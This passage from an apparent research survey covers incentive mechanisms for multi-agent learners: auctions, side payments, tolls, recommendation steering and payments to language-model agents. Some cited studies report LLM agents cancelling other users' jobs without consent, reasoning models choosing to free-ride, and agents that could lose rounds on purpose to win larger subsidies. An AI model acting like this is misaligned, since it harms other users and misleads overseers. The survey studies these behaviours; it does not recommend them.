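The network's structure guarantees that reporting a higher value never lowers a task's chance of being accepted, and that reporting a longer duration or greater resource needs never raises it. If a task is accepted, its owner pays the lowest value the network would have accepted for it. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is each owner's best choice whatever the others report. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network has learned.

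The constraint matters in practice. Dehghan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network without it and searched for lies that would benefit an agent. They found such lies in 43 per cent of the situations they checked for the most exploitable version of that network, and in 29 per cent for a network that treated value correctly but had no constraint on duration or resource needs.

On a stream of tasks needing different combinations of four resources, the constrained network achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper limit on total value. A simpler linear rule reached 93.8 per cent, and accepting tasks in order of arrival reached 89.0 per cent. This stream was chosen because a linear rule can't represent the best decisions there. On one of the simpler streams, the linear rule reached 99.2 per cent.

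The payments took more than 94 per cent of the value created in the four-resource test, leaving owners very little. The guarantee assumes that each owner appears only once, which rules out most taxi fleets and charging networks.

*Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) comes closer to GIFF because its bids are Q-values from a trained agent. It treats computers in a simulated 13-machine network as bidders for defensive actions, such as analysing or restoring a machine. A neural network runs the auction and learns to raise revenue while reducing regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying.

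Regret came close to zero within 10,000 training steps, but Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the learned auction is not fully strategyproof. VCG, an exactly strategyproof auction that needs no training, scored 2.676 on their revenue measure, and they describe the learned auction's revenue as competitive. A coordinator who wants a high total rather than high revenue therefore has little reason to prefer the learned auction where VCG is practical to compute. The experiment also provides little evidence about real conflicts of interest, because all the Q-values came from one agent defending the whole network.

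### Will agents take part?

Critical payments are individually rational, meaning that an honest agent never does worse than it would by staying out and getting nothing. But an agent's real alternative may be better than nothing. Without an arbitrator, A and B would race to the charger, and if each arrived first half the time, A's expected value would be 2 and B's would be 1.5.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Paid to the coordinator |
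|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the charger | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second-price auction | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| GIFF, when it chooses B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The auction produces a higher total than the race (4 against 3.5), but both vehicles would prefer to race because the coordinator takes 3. A refund of 1.5 each, fixed in advance, would leave A with 2.5 and B with 1.5, so neither would be worse off than in the race. Under GIFF, A would give up an expected 2 by taking part. GIFF therefore needs a way to enforce its decision, such as a charger that unlocks only for the assigned vehicle.

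### Promises that need not be paid

A coordinator without that power can offer money. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can't change a game's rules, forbid actions or collect payments. The outsider can only promise to pay agents for particular outcomes, and the agents must believe the promise.

In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. The fast one is worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and the slow one is worth 4. Sharing a provider halves its value for both. Their combined value is highest, at 10, when they choose different providers, but neither knows what the other will do.

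The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, become:

| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. So they choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

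Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5 instead of 3, mutual cooperation costs 2 per agent, or 4 in total, every time they play.

In the charger example, suppose the coordinator wants A to pass while B charges. A could gain 2 by racing instead, so the coordinator must pay A 2. It must also promise A slightly more than 4 if both vehicles pass, but it never has to pay this because B will always charge. GIFF gets the same allocation without payments because it can enforce the allocation.

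These promises work on agents that can understand them. If A has fixed Q-values, it will still value the charger at 4 even when B is racing for it, so a payment of 2 would not close its action gap of 4. The coordinator must also know the payoffs in advance and see what each agent does.

### Side payments between agents

Agents can also pay each other. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) developed Coco-Q (short for "cooperative/competitive"), a form of Q-learning for two players who can make binding agreements. The players choose the joint action with the highest combined payoff, then divide that payoff according to how well each could do against the other.

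At the charger, the highest total is 4, when A charges. If the vehicles compete instead, the largest lead that A can guarantee over B is 0.5, because racing gives them 2 and 1.5. The coco values are

$$A:\ \tfrac{1}{2}(4+0.5)=2.25, \qquad B:\ \tfrac{1}{2}(4-0.5)=1.75.$$

A therefore charges, and pays B 1.75. Both do better than they would by racing, and all the money stays between them. In a longer game, Q-values replace these immediate payoffs. Each agent then needs a Q-value for every combination of both agents' actions, and the agents in GIFF don't have those values.

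In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) extend the method to larger groups. They measure the bargaining power of every possible coalition against everyone else, and the resulting payments always sum to zero. Twelve players can form 4,095 coalitions, so Chen and colleagues estimate the values from a random sample.

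Coco payments give agents a reason to cooperate, but not to report their values honestly. If A's owner claims that charging is worth only 3.1, A still gets the charger and its payment falls from 1.75 to about 1.53. If B's owner claims 3.9 instead of 3, the payment B receives rises to about 1.98. The payments also reflect bargaining power rather than need. B receives 1.75 because it could have raced A for the charger, and it would receive the same amount even if its payoff record were 10 and A's were 2.

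Side payments can support honesty in some settings. In *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, Li and Duan (2025) study players who compete for channels whose quality they can learn only by trying them. Selfish play can make the price of anarchy infinite. A planner could recommend channels based on the players' reports, but players benefit from misleading it. Li and Duan prove that no scheme based on information alone can solve this problem. They combine recommendations with balanced side payments, which makes honest reporting worthwhile and achieves the best total reward.

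### Which methods need training?

| Method | What needs training | Does it secure honest reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical payments with fixed Q-values | Nothing | Yes, in one round, if the allocation rule passes Myerson's test and owners don't collude |
| Dai and colleagues | Nothing beforehand, but the planner updates its prices during use | Nearly, at equilibrium, with impatient agents |
| Dehghan and colleagues | The allocation rule: 6.5 hours by reinforcement learning, or 261 seconds by copying an existing rule | Yes, if each owner appears once |
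| Pham and colleagues | The agent that supplies the Q-values, and the auction | Approximately |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz | Nothing, but the coordinator must know the payoffs | It doesn't ask for reports |
| Coco-Q and Chen and colleagues' extension | Q-values for joint actions | No |
| Li and Duan | Nothing beforehand, but the players learn about the channels during use | Yes, in their channel-sharing game |

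## What changes if the agents keep learning while they are steered?

If the agents keep learning, the effects of a bonus feed back into the values they learn, so the coordinator has to keep adjusting. It can change either what the agents observe or the rewards they receive.

### How learning absorbs a bonus

Suppose charging is worth 3 to vehicle B, and the coordinator wants B to win the charger against any vehicle that values it at less than 5. The coordinator sets a bonus of 2, which the arbitrator adds to B's Q-value. The coordinator also gives B a reward of 2 each time B charges.

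At first B competes at 3 + 2 = 5, as intended. But B learns from the payments. If each charging session moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new return of 5, the estimate will include half of the bonus after seven sessions. Eventually B's own Q-value is 5, the arbitrator still adds 2, and B competes at 7. The bonus has in effect doubled to 4, so B beats a vehicle that values the charger at 6. That lowers the total by 3, although the coordinator meant to give up at most 2.

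The inflation can be much larger when the payments continue. If B charges at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the payments raise its value for charging by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. They also raise its value for passing by 18, because B expects to collect again from the next step, so the gap between the two actions still grows by only 2. But GIFF calculates fairness gains from the whole Q-value, so it would treat B as about to gain 20 more than it really will, unless the payoff record also counts the payments.

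Adding the bonus only at the decision avoids the double counting, but the agent still learns from what it is steered into doing. In the three-cell corridor, the agent valued stepping right at 0.976 and left at 0.792, and a lasting bonus of 0.2 for stepping left kept it from ever reaching the reward. What happens next depends on the learning algorithm:

- A **Sarsa** learner estimates the value of what it actually does. While it keeps stepping left, its value for left falls towards zero. The gap soon exceeds 0.2, and the agent turns right again. With occasional exploration, its value for right would settle near 0.8, so a coordinator who wanted it to keep going left would need a bonus of more than 0.8.
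- A **Q-learning** agent assumes it will take its own best action next. Its values stay at 0.976 and 0.792 however long the steering lasts, so the bonus of 0.2 keeps working and the agent keeps expecting a reward that never comes.

An unpaid bonus can therefore stop working on one learner and keep working indefinitely on another. Learning can also help the coordinator. On the two roads, a fixed toll worked only on drivers who were still updating their estimates.

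### Steering by recommendation

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, leave the agents' rewards alone and change what they observe. Their test case is the Braess network, in which drivers have an upper and a lower route to the same destination. Each route has one road that always takes 1 unit of time and one congested road that takes as long as the share of drivers using it. A free shortcut also lets drivers cross over and use both congested roads. If the shares of drivers going up, going down and crossing are $x_u$, $x_d$ and $x_c$, the travel times are

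$$t_u = 1 + x_u + x_c, \qquad t_d = 1 + x_d + x_c, \qquad t_c = (x_u + x_c) + (x_d + x_c).$$

Taking the shortcut replaces a road that takes 1 unit of time with one that takes at most 1, so it is never slower. Selfish drivers therefore all take it, and each trip takes 2 units. If half the drivers went up and half went down, each trip would take 1.5 units, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Closing the shortcut would save every driver the same 0.5 units, so the goal of lowering total travel time doesn't conflict with fairness here.

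The better outcome is hard to maintain because it isn't an equilibrium. When the drivers split evenly, a driver who crosses arrives after 1 unit instead of 1.5.

The drivers are Q-learners. Before each trip the coordinator shows each driver a label, which can be the name of a route or an arbitrary signal such as a colour. The driver's table of Q-values has one row per label, and the driver normally takes the route with the highest value in that row. Suppose one driver's table looks like this:

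| Label | Up | Down | Cross | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.55 | Up |
| Blue | −1.75 | −1.60 | −1.52 | Cross |

A coordinator that wants this driver to go up shows red, which would always work if the table were frozen. Suppose instead that the driver keeps learning at a rate of 0.1, as in the experiments, and each trip up takes 1.7. After three trips, the value of going up under red has dropped to −1.554, below the −1.55 for crossing, so red no longer works.

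The coordinator can also use learning to its advantage. If it shows blue when the shortcut is crowded and crossing takes 2, the driver's value for crossing under blue falls to −1.61 after two trips, so the driver goes down when it next sees blue.

Carissimo and colleagues' algorithm does this for the whole population before every trip:

1. It reads every driver's table and finds the route that each label would trigger.
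2. It estimates the travel times and how each label would change the driver's values.
3. It assigns labels that split as many drivers as possible between up and down.
4. It gives the remaining drivers labels that should improve their later choices, for example by making them cross when crossing is slow.

The labels have to vary, because a driver who always sees the same label uses a single row of the table and learns as if there were no labels. In the network without the shortcut, two rounds of labels were enough to produce an even split. The coordinator could then leave the labels unchanged, because an even split is an equilibrium there.

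### More labels and more drivers

Carissimo and colleagues prove that adding a label never reduces the set of actions a coordinator can trigger. If an action has probability *p* of being the best in each new row, the chance that none of *m* labels triggers it is (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* = 1/3, that is about 30 per cent for three labels and under 2 per cent for ten. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the rows as independent, but a driver fills in every row by using the same roads, where crossing usually looks best.

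The experiments used 100 to 900 drivers and 3 to 93 labels, with 40 runs of 10,000 trips for each combination. The drivers' random exploration faded to zero during each run.

| Labels shown | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, 3 labels | Average time of 2, as at the equilibrium |
| None | Better than the equilibrium, but short of the optimum |
| Chosen by the algorithm, 3 labels | About the same as none, reached slightly sooner |
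| Chosen by the algorithm, 93 labels | Very close to the optimum of 1.5 |

The algorithm beat both alternatives across the range of population sizes. The results without labels show that Q-learners don't necessarily reach the equilibrium on their own, so the coordinator accounts for only part of the improvement over the equilibrium value of 2, and for almost none of it when there are only three labels.

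The coordinator in these experiments also had an unrealistic amount of information, since it could read every driver's Q-values and knew the best split in advance. The fading exploration helped too, because it made the drivers' choices easier to predict, and drivers who have stopped experimenting are unlikely to discover that the shortcut has become fast.

### Why better learners would resist

An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action, given what everyone else did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many standard learning algorithms are no-regret.

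Carissimo and colleagues expect that recommendations cannot steer no-regret learners, because in this game such learners converge to the equilibrium. They present this as a hypothesis, but the travel times support it. With many drivers, one who goes up takes $x_u$ longer than by crossing, and one who goes down takes $x_d$ longer. The average regret per trip, compared with always crossing, is therefore

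$$x_u^2 + x_d^2.$$

At the even split, this is 0.5 and never shrinks. Whatever labels the coordinator shows, it can approach zero only if almost everyone crosses. Steering by recommendation works here because the drivers learn imperfectly, so a manufacturer that improved their learning could undo the steering.

This also makes the method's effect on autonomy hard to judge. The drivers choose for themselves and pay no toll, and all of them arrive sooner than they would at the equilibrium. But they stay off the shortcut because the coordinator has led them to believe it is slower than it is, which Carissimo and colleagues describe as "tricking" the learners.

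They also measured trust in a version where each label names a route. A recommendation is aligned if the driver has learned to follow it, and manipulative if the coordinator knows that the driver will do something else. The algorithm that ignored alignment generally achieved the shortest travel times but made many misaligned recommendations. An algorithm that put alignment first kept more of the drivers' trust but usually saved less time.

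The same technique could serve other goals, such as filling a private toll road. Carissimo and colleagues write that their model "should be as alarming as it may be insightful". A toll is easier to defend in this respect because it changes what a route costs but leaves the driver's beliefs about travel times accurate.

### Paying learners to switch equilibrium

Payments can influence no-regret learners by changing which action would have been best. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches a repeated game and can pay the agents but not fine them. The mediator tries to move them to a different equilibrium, which may have a higher total payoff.

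Take a stag hunt in which two agents get 1 each for hunting a stag together. An agent gets 0.5 for hunting hares whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting a stag alone. Learners who start with hares may never leave them. The mediator offers a small payment α to any agent that hunts the stag, plus 1 if its partner doesn't join in. With α = 0.1, an agent's payoffs become:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hares |
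|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hunt hares | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hunting the stag is now better in both cases, so a no-regret learner must eventually do it almost all the time. Once both agents do, the mediator pays only 0.1 each per round. The larger payment protects an agent that hunts the stag when the other does not, so it is rarely needed. Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises worked the same way. The extra α makes the agents strictly prefer the target.

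If the mediator knows the number of rounds in advance, it can choose a smaller α for a longer game. Zhang and colleagues prove that when regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds *T*, both the average payment and the distance from the target outcome shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4). For two agents with a regret of at most √*T*, their bound on the average payment falls below 0.1 only after about 10 million rounds, and each further halving takes 16 times as many rounds.

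The total the mediator may have to pay still grows, roughly as *T*^(3/4). No fixed total budget is enough for every game and every no-regret learner. In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, the agents play the worse equilibrium except in rounds when the mediator offers enough to break it, and in those rounds they take the money. Each such round can cost the mediator more than 0.5, so a budget of 100 pays for fewer than 200 of them. Once the budget runs out, the agents can stay at the worse equilibrium forever with little regret.

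The guarantee also requires that the mediator know the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret, and that the target already be an equilibrium. The even split in the Braess network isn't an equilibrium, so each driver would need a payment of about 0.5 on every trip to give up the shortcut, and that payment would never shrink.

Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves agents make, not what they would have done at other points in the game. Any fixed cap on individual payments then fails in some games. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with the length of the game, but the guaranteed rate drops to *T*^(−1/8), so halving the limit takes 256 times as many rounds. In practice, the agents moved much faster than this guarantee. In most of the games Zhang and colleagues tested, a small constant cap was enough to bring a standard game-playing algorithm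 to the exact equilibrium.

Recommendations become useful again when combined with payments, because payments alone cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. A mediator that uses both can steer them to any outcome in which following its recommendations is already each agent's best response to the others following theirs. In the earlier game of chicken, that includes the mediated outcome with an average joint payoff of 10.5.

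A mediator may not need to know the agents' payoffs in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show how to infer the payoffs from how no-regret learners respond to payments, and then use them to steer the learners. Agents may also pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies users who allow this, and examines when every user would be content to pay nothing.

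### Tolls that change more slowly than the drivers

A coordinator that can charge as well as pay can aim for outcomes that aren't equilibria to begin with. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, base each agent's charge on its externality, the cost that its behaviour imposes on everyone else. After observing what the agents do, the operator moves the current charge *p* part of the way towards the current externality *e*:

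$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,e.$$

The step β must be small compared with how fast the agents learn, so that they have almost settled before the charge changes much.

In the Braess network, one more driver on a congested road delays the others by a total equal to the share of drivers already there. Suppose the operator starts with no tolls, uses β = 0.2 and lets the drivers settle after each change. The travel times in the table exclude the tolls.

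| Toll on each congested road | Drivers who cross | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 1.68 |
| 0.32 | 36% | 1.56 |
| 0.39 | 22% | 1.52 |
| 0.44 | 13% | 1.51 |

The tolls approach 0.5, where nobody crosses and the average time is 1.5. The operator needs to know the traffic on each road and how quickly congestion builds up, but not the drivers' Q-values or learning algorithm.

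Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if the charges and behaviour stop changing, the social cost is the lowest possible. Their proof requires each set of charges to have a unique equilibrium that varies smoothly with the charges. It also requires the social cost to be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. For road networks, they prove the same result for the traffic on each road.

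Adjusting tolls in whichever direction reduces total travel time is a more obvious approach, but it can get stuck. Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals the share of drivers using it, and one toll is more than 1 higher than the other. Everyone takes the road with the lower toll, so the average travel time is 1 instead of the 0.5 that an even split would give. Changing either toll slightly doesn't make anyone switch roads, so total travel time stays the same and the operator has no reason to adjust the tolls. The externality rule lowers the toll on the empty road towards 0 and moves the other towards 1, which eventually brings some drivers back to the empty road.

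Proving that the charges settle takes stronger assumptions. For any fixed charge, the agents' learning must converge to the equilibrium from any starting point. For road tolls, Maheshwari and colleagues guarantee convergence only from nearby starting points, and only if every route that ties for cheapest carries some traffic. The Braess network fails this last condition because, at tolls of 0.5, the shortcut costs the same as the other routes but is empty. The tolls in the table still converge because the example assumes that drivers settle each time. Real Q-learners might not, since earlier work that Carissimo and colleagues replicated found that Q-learners can behave chaotically in this network. An operator could then wait a long time for a stable pattern.

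### Learning what the agents want while steering them

An operator cannot calculate the right charge if it depends on the agents' private preferences. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) therefore estimates the agents' marginal costs from their responses to earlier incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* does so where actions also affect later conditions.

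Its example is pollution in waterways shared by several countries. Pollution changes according to a known linear equation, and each country has a quadratic cost for pollution and for cleaning it up, with weights that the planner doesn't know. Each season, the planner announces taxes and subsidies that depend on pollution and clean-up effort. The countries respond, and the planner uses a noisy record of the season to update its estimates of their preferences.

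The planner then calculates the payments that would be best if its estimates were correct, and adds a small random change. Without these changes, it might see the countries respond to nearly the same payments every season and learn little more. The changes shrink over time, so the payments stay closer to the calculated best as the estimates improve.

With probability one, the scheme drives both the average excess social cost, compared with a planner that knew everything, and the average net flow of money into or out of the system toward zero. The guaranteed speed is slower when more numbers are needed to describe the shared environment. With two numbers, such as the pollution levels in two waterways, halving the upper bound on the average excess cost takes about 32 times as many seasons. With ten, it takes about 2 million times as many. Both figures assume the best rate of probing.

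A simulation with three countries and two waterways was more encouraging. The planner's estimates improved steadily, while those of a planner without probes stalled at a much larger error. But the observations contained very little noise, and the simulated countries behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

That behaviour is the most demanding assumption. In every season, the countries must immediately play the exact equilibrium for the announced payments, with each committing to a plan for the whole season, so only the planner learns gradually. The countries must also ignore how their choices affect later payments. A country that understood the scheme could clean up less than it would like for a few seasons, so that the planner overestimated its costs and offered a larger subsidy. An agent under GIFF has the same kind of incentive to lose a round on purpose to look poor, and shrinking the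 probes does not remove it.

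## Can incentives steer language-model agents whose weights stay fixed?

Reinforcement learners respond to a new tax gradually, as it changes the rewards they receive. An agent built on a large language model can respond the first time it reads about the tax, without any change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). But such an agent doesn't usually provide a Q-value for each action, so a coordinator can't calculate the action gap that an incentive has to close. The coordinator can only state a price, payment or sanction in the agent's input and rely on the model to take it into account. The model may not choose the action with the highest payoff, so the coordinator has to find the right incentive by experiment.

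### Payments that agents negotiate

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the agents set the payments themselves. It uses the two-agent Escape Room, where one agent can pull the lever and lose 1 while the other leaves and earns 10. Together they earn 9, but each would rather be the one who leaves. In this version, each loses 1 if both choose the same action.

The method divides the 9 by the Shapley value, which is an agent's contribution averaged over every order in which the group could form. Neither agent can escape alone, so each is due 4.5. The one that leaves therefore pays the other 5.5. Both roles now earn the same, and the agents only have to agree on who does what. They do this in three steps:

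1. Before acting, each agent states its plan and judges whether it helps or harms the others. An agent that helps asks for payment, and one that harms offers it.
2. The others accept, refuse or make a counter-offer.
3. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and negotiate a final division.

Hua and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3. Agents consistently failed when they could not negotiate, and ordinary negotiation worked only occasionally. Agents that used only the reasoning from the method's first step cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement could take too much. The full method produced cooperation and a division close to the Shapley values.

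In a longer game, four heroes fought a boss. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing or drawing the boss's attacks earned 0.5. Agents with ordinary negotiation mostly attacked, whereas those with the full method shared the defensive work and performed better as a team. A third experiment, in a simulated software company, compared each role's share of the reward with a benchmark based on its output. Most roles received close to their benchmark, but on one project the chief technology officer received 25 per cent against a benchmark of 5 to 12 per cent. This experiment did not test whether payments changed the agents' behaviour.

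These results don't isolate the effect of payment, because the method also explains to each agent how it affects the others. The published formula for the final step is also wrong, because it counts only an agent's contribution to the full group. In Escape Room, that contribution is 9 for each agent, since neither could succeed without the other. The formula would therefore give the two agents a total of 18 when there is only 9 to divide.

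"Fair" here means that agents are paid according to their contribution, which can differ greatly from an equal split. In the charger example, A could earn 4 alone and B could earn 3 alone, but together they could earn only 4. Their Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5, so A would charge and pay B 1.5. Like Coco-Q's payments, this payment does not depend on what each vehicle has received in the past.

### Contracts and mediators

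Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several mechanisms across four social dilemmas, including a public goods game. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), and instructed every model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 per cent is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

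| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, without that history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A contract moves points between players according to what they do. In the three-player public goods game, contributing leaves a player half a point worse off whatever the others do, but raises the other two players' combined payoff by one point. If every free-rider has to give 0.6 points to the others, contributing becomes each player's best choice. The models wrote such contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winning contract. In this game, 94 per cent of their proposals would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

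The 80 per cent is the total for all the models, and their individual earnings were uneven. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent under contracts, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 45 per cent. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models, contracts and mediators both produced almost full cooperation. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from weaker models that used the mechanisms badly.

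The mediator resembles GIFF's arbitrator, but using it is optional. It publishes its plan in advance and chooses actions only for agents that delegate to it. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), mediation was also the best of eight arrangements for a market of 18 self-interested DeepSeek-V3 agents. The agents bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Ng and Shen then refined the prompts of disruptive agents over six versions. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 per cent, but trade never collapsed.

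Letting agents write the rules has its own risks. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a simulated resource enacted taxes, catch limits and other laws as computer code. Mistral Small 4 agents passed a law that topped up poor members' accounts without taking the money from the treasury, so the simulator would have cancelled it whenever it applied. The trial run did not reveal the fault because no member was poor enough to qualify. Another law removed no one in its trial run, but four of the five agents were gone two rounds later.

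### Does the size of the payment matter?

If a stated payment works like a bonus on a Q-value, it should have no effect until it closes the action gap and should then change the decision. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested almost exactly this. An agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35. Alternatively, it can give that up and pay a fee *k* to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. A scripted partner then makes the right choice, which earns a team reward of 1. If the agent's share of that reward is α, checking pays when

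$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

With a fee of 0.10, the agent gains from checking only if its share exceeds 0.45. Changing the share redistributes the team reward without changing its total. Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model, and three models switched between checking and not checking close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they checked when checking would lose them 0.05, make no difference or gain them 0.05.

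| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

Near the threshold, these models behaved much like greedy agents with Q-values. But the share is a real payment, unlike a bonus in GIFF, so a larger share leaves less for the partner.

The resemblance also has limits. Across all cases where checking would cost the agent more than it earned, Opus 4.8 still checked 46 per cent of the time, and Fable 5 checked 98 per cent of the time. Both models identified the better-paying option in every comprehension test. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. The extra checking raises the team's total, which would suit a coordinator who wanted more of it, but a fee meant to discourage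 unnecessary checks would have little effect on Fable 5.

Yet when the partner was another model instead of a script, a fee of 0.15 cut Fable 5's rate of checking from 56 per cent to 6 per cent. Part of the difference from the scripted case may be that Fable 5 could no longer count on the partner to do its share. A coordinator still can't assume that a model's response to a price in one task will hold in another.

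Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that smaller Qwen 2.5 models were similarly insensitive to the details of a game. They contributed more to a public pot when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But they still contributed in the final round, which the instructions had identified, even though each token they gave returned only 0.4 to them and could no longer influence anyone.

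### When a reward or sanction has no effect

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent agents will respond to liability, subsidies and punishment even if nobody trained them to, as long as they learn of the consequence and it helps or hinders their goals. The second condition is harder to ensure, because a coordinator may not know what a model's goals are, or whether it has any beyond its instructions.

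Asking a model what it prefers may not help in choosing an incentive. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) estimated how much seven models valued different outcomes by having them choose between pairs. The estimates predicted 94 per cent of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since a direct instruction to try hard improved most of their work.

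This is a serious obstacle to motivating a model by offering it outcomes that match its stated preferences. It is less of a problem for an arbitrator, which needs values only to decide which agent gets the resource. An arbitrator could in principle use estimates like these in place of Q-values. But each model's estimates come from its own choices, so they have no common unit and can't be added across agents.

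The evidence on sanctions is not encouraging either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), as summarised by Ng and Shen, studied public goods games where agents could pay to punish one another. Traditional models contributed 69 to 94 per cent, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 per cent and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a simulated town of Grok agents and found that sanctions did not change the later behaviour of the agents that received them.

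Even a clear response to a payment reveals little about what caused it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that such a response doesn't establish that the model represents its situation in terms of profit or self-interest. A coordinator can calculate how any bonus will affect a Q-learner, because the learner's stored values directly determine its choice. With a language model, the coordinator can rely only on how the model responded to payments already tried.

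### Losses that a price may not recover

Incentives can help only where agents perform badly because of their goals. *Worse Together* suggests that this is often not the main problem. When separate Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget and could message each other, they completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and a toll on computing time would not make the idle agents act.

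GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. A fine might discourage this, but it could also lower the total, because runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

Users described the importance of their jobs only in words, so a price per unit of computing might still have helped the agents compare the jobs. *Worse Together* did not test this.

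In another of its environments, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking. Agents almost always sent a user's special request to the agent placing the order, but the message was in that agent's input only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it placed the order. An agent can't respond to an offer it hasn't read. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when those runs were repeated without the block. The block worked by controlling which actions were possible, like a charger that unlocks only for the assigned vehicle.

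### Training a few agents instead

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) leave the payoffs unchanged and train a few "seed" agents to argue for cooperation. They tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, where each team discusses its move and then votes. One fine-tuned Qwen3-14B seed among four unmodified copies of the same model raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the seed could announce its vote but not give reasons, the rate was only 38 per cent.

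Defecting still earned more points whichever choice the other team made, so the untrained agents were not simply maximising their payoff. A contract can work on an agent that cares only about its own points, whereas a seed needs teammates it can persuade. Seeds can influence agents whose payoffs the coordinator doesn't control, and the coordinator trains only the seed. The effect was smaller in a public goods game, where four seeds raised the untrained agents' contributions from 58.5 to 73.4 per cent.

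When Hsing and colleagues replaced a single seed with an untrained agent after cooperation had stabilised, the cooperation rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent but remained far above that of teams that had never had a seed. The untrained agents' weights hadn't changed, but their input still included the result of the previous round. Agents with fixed weights can therefore change their behaviour, whereas a greedy agent with a frozen table of Q-values could not. After a coordinator changes a price, the agents may still be responding to what happened under the old one.
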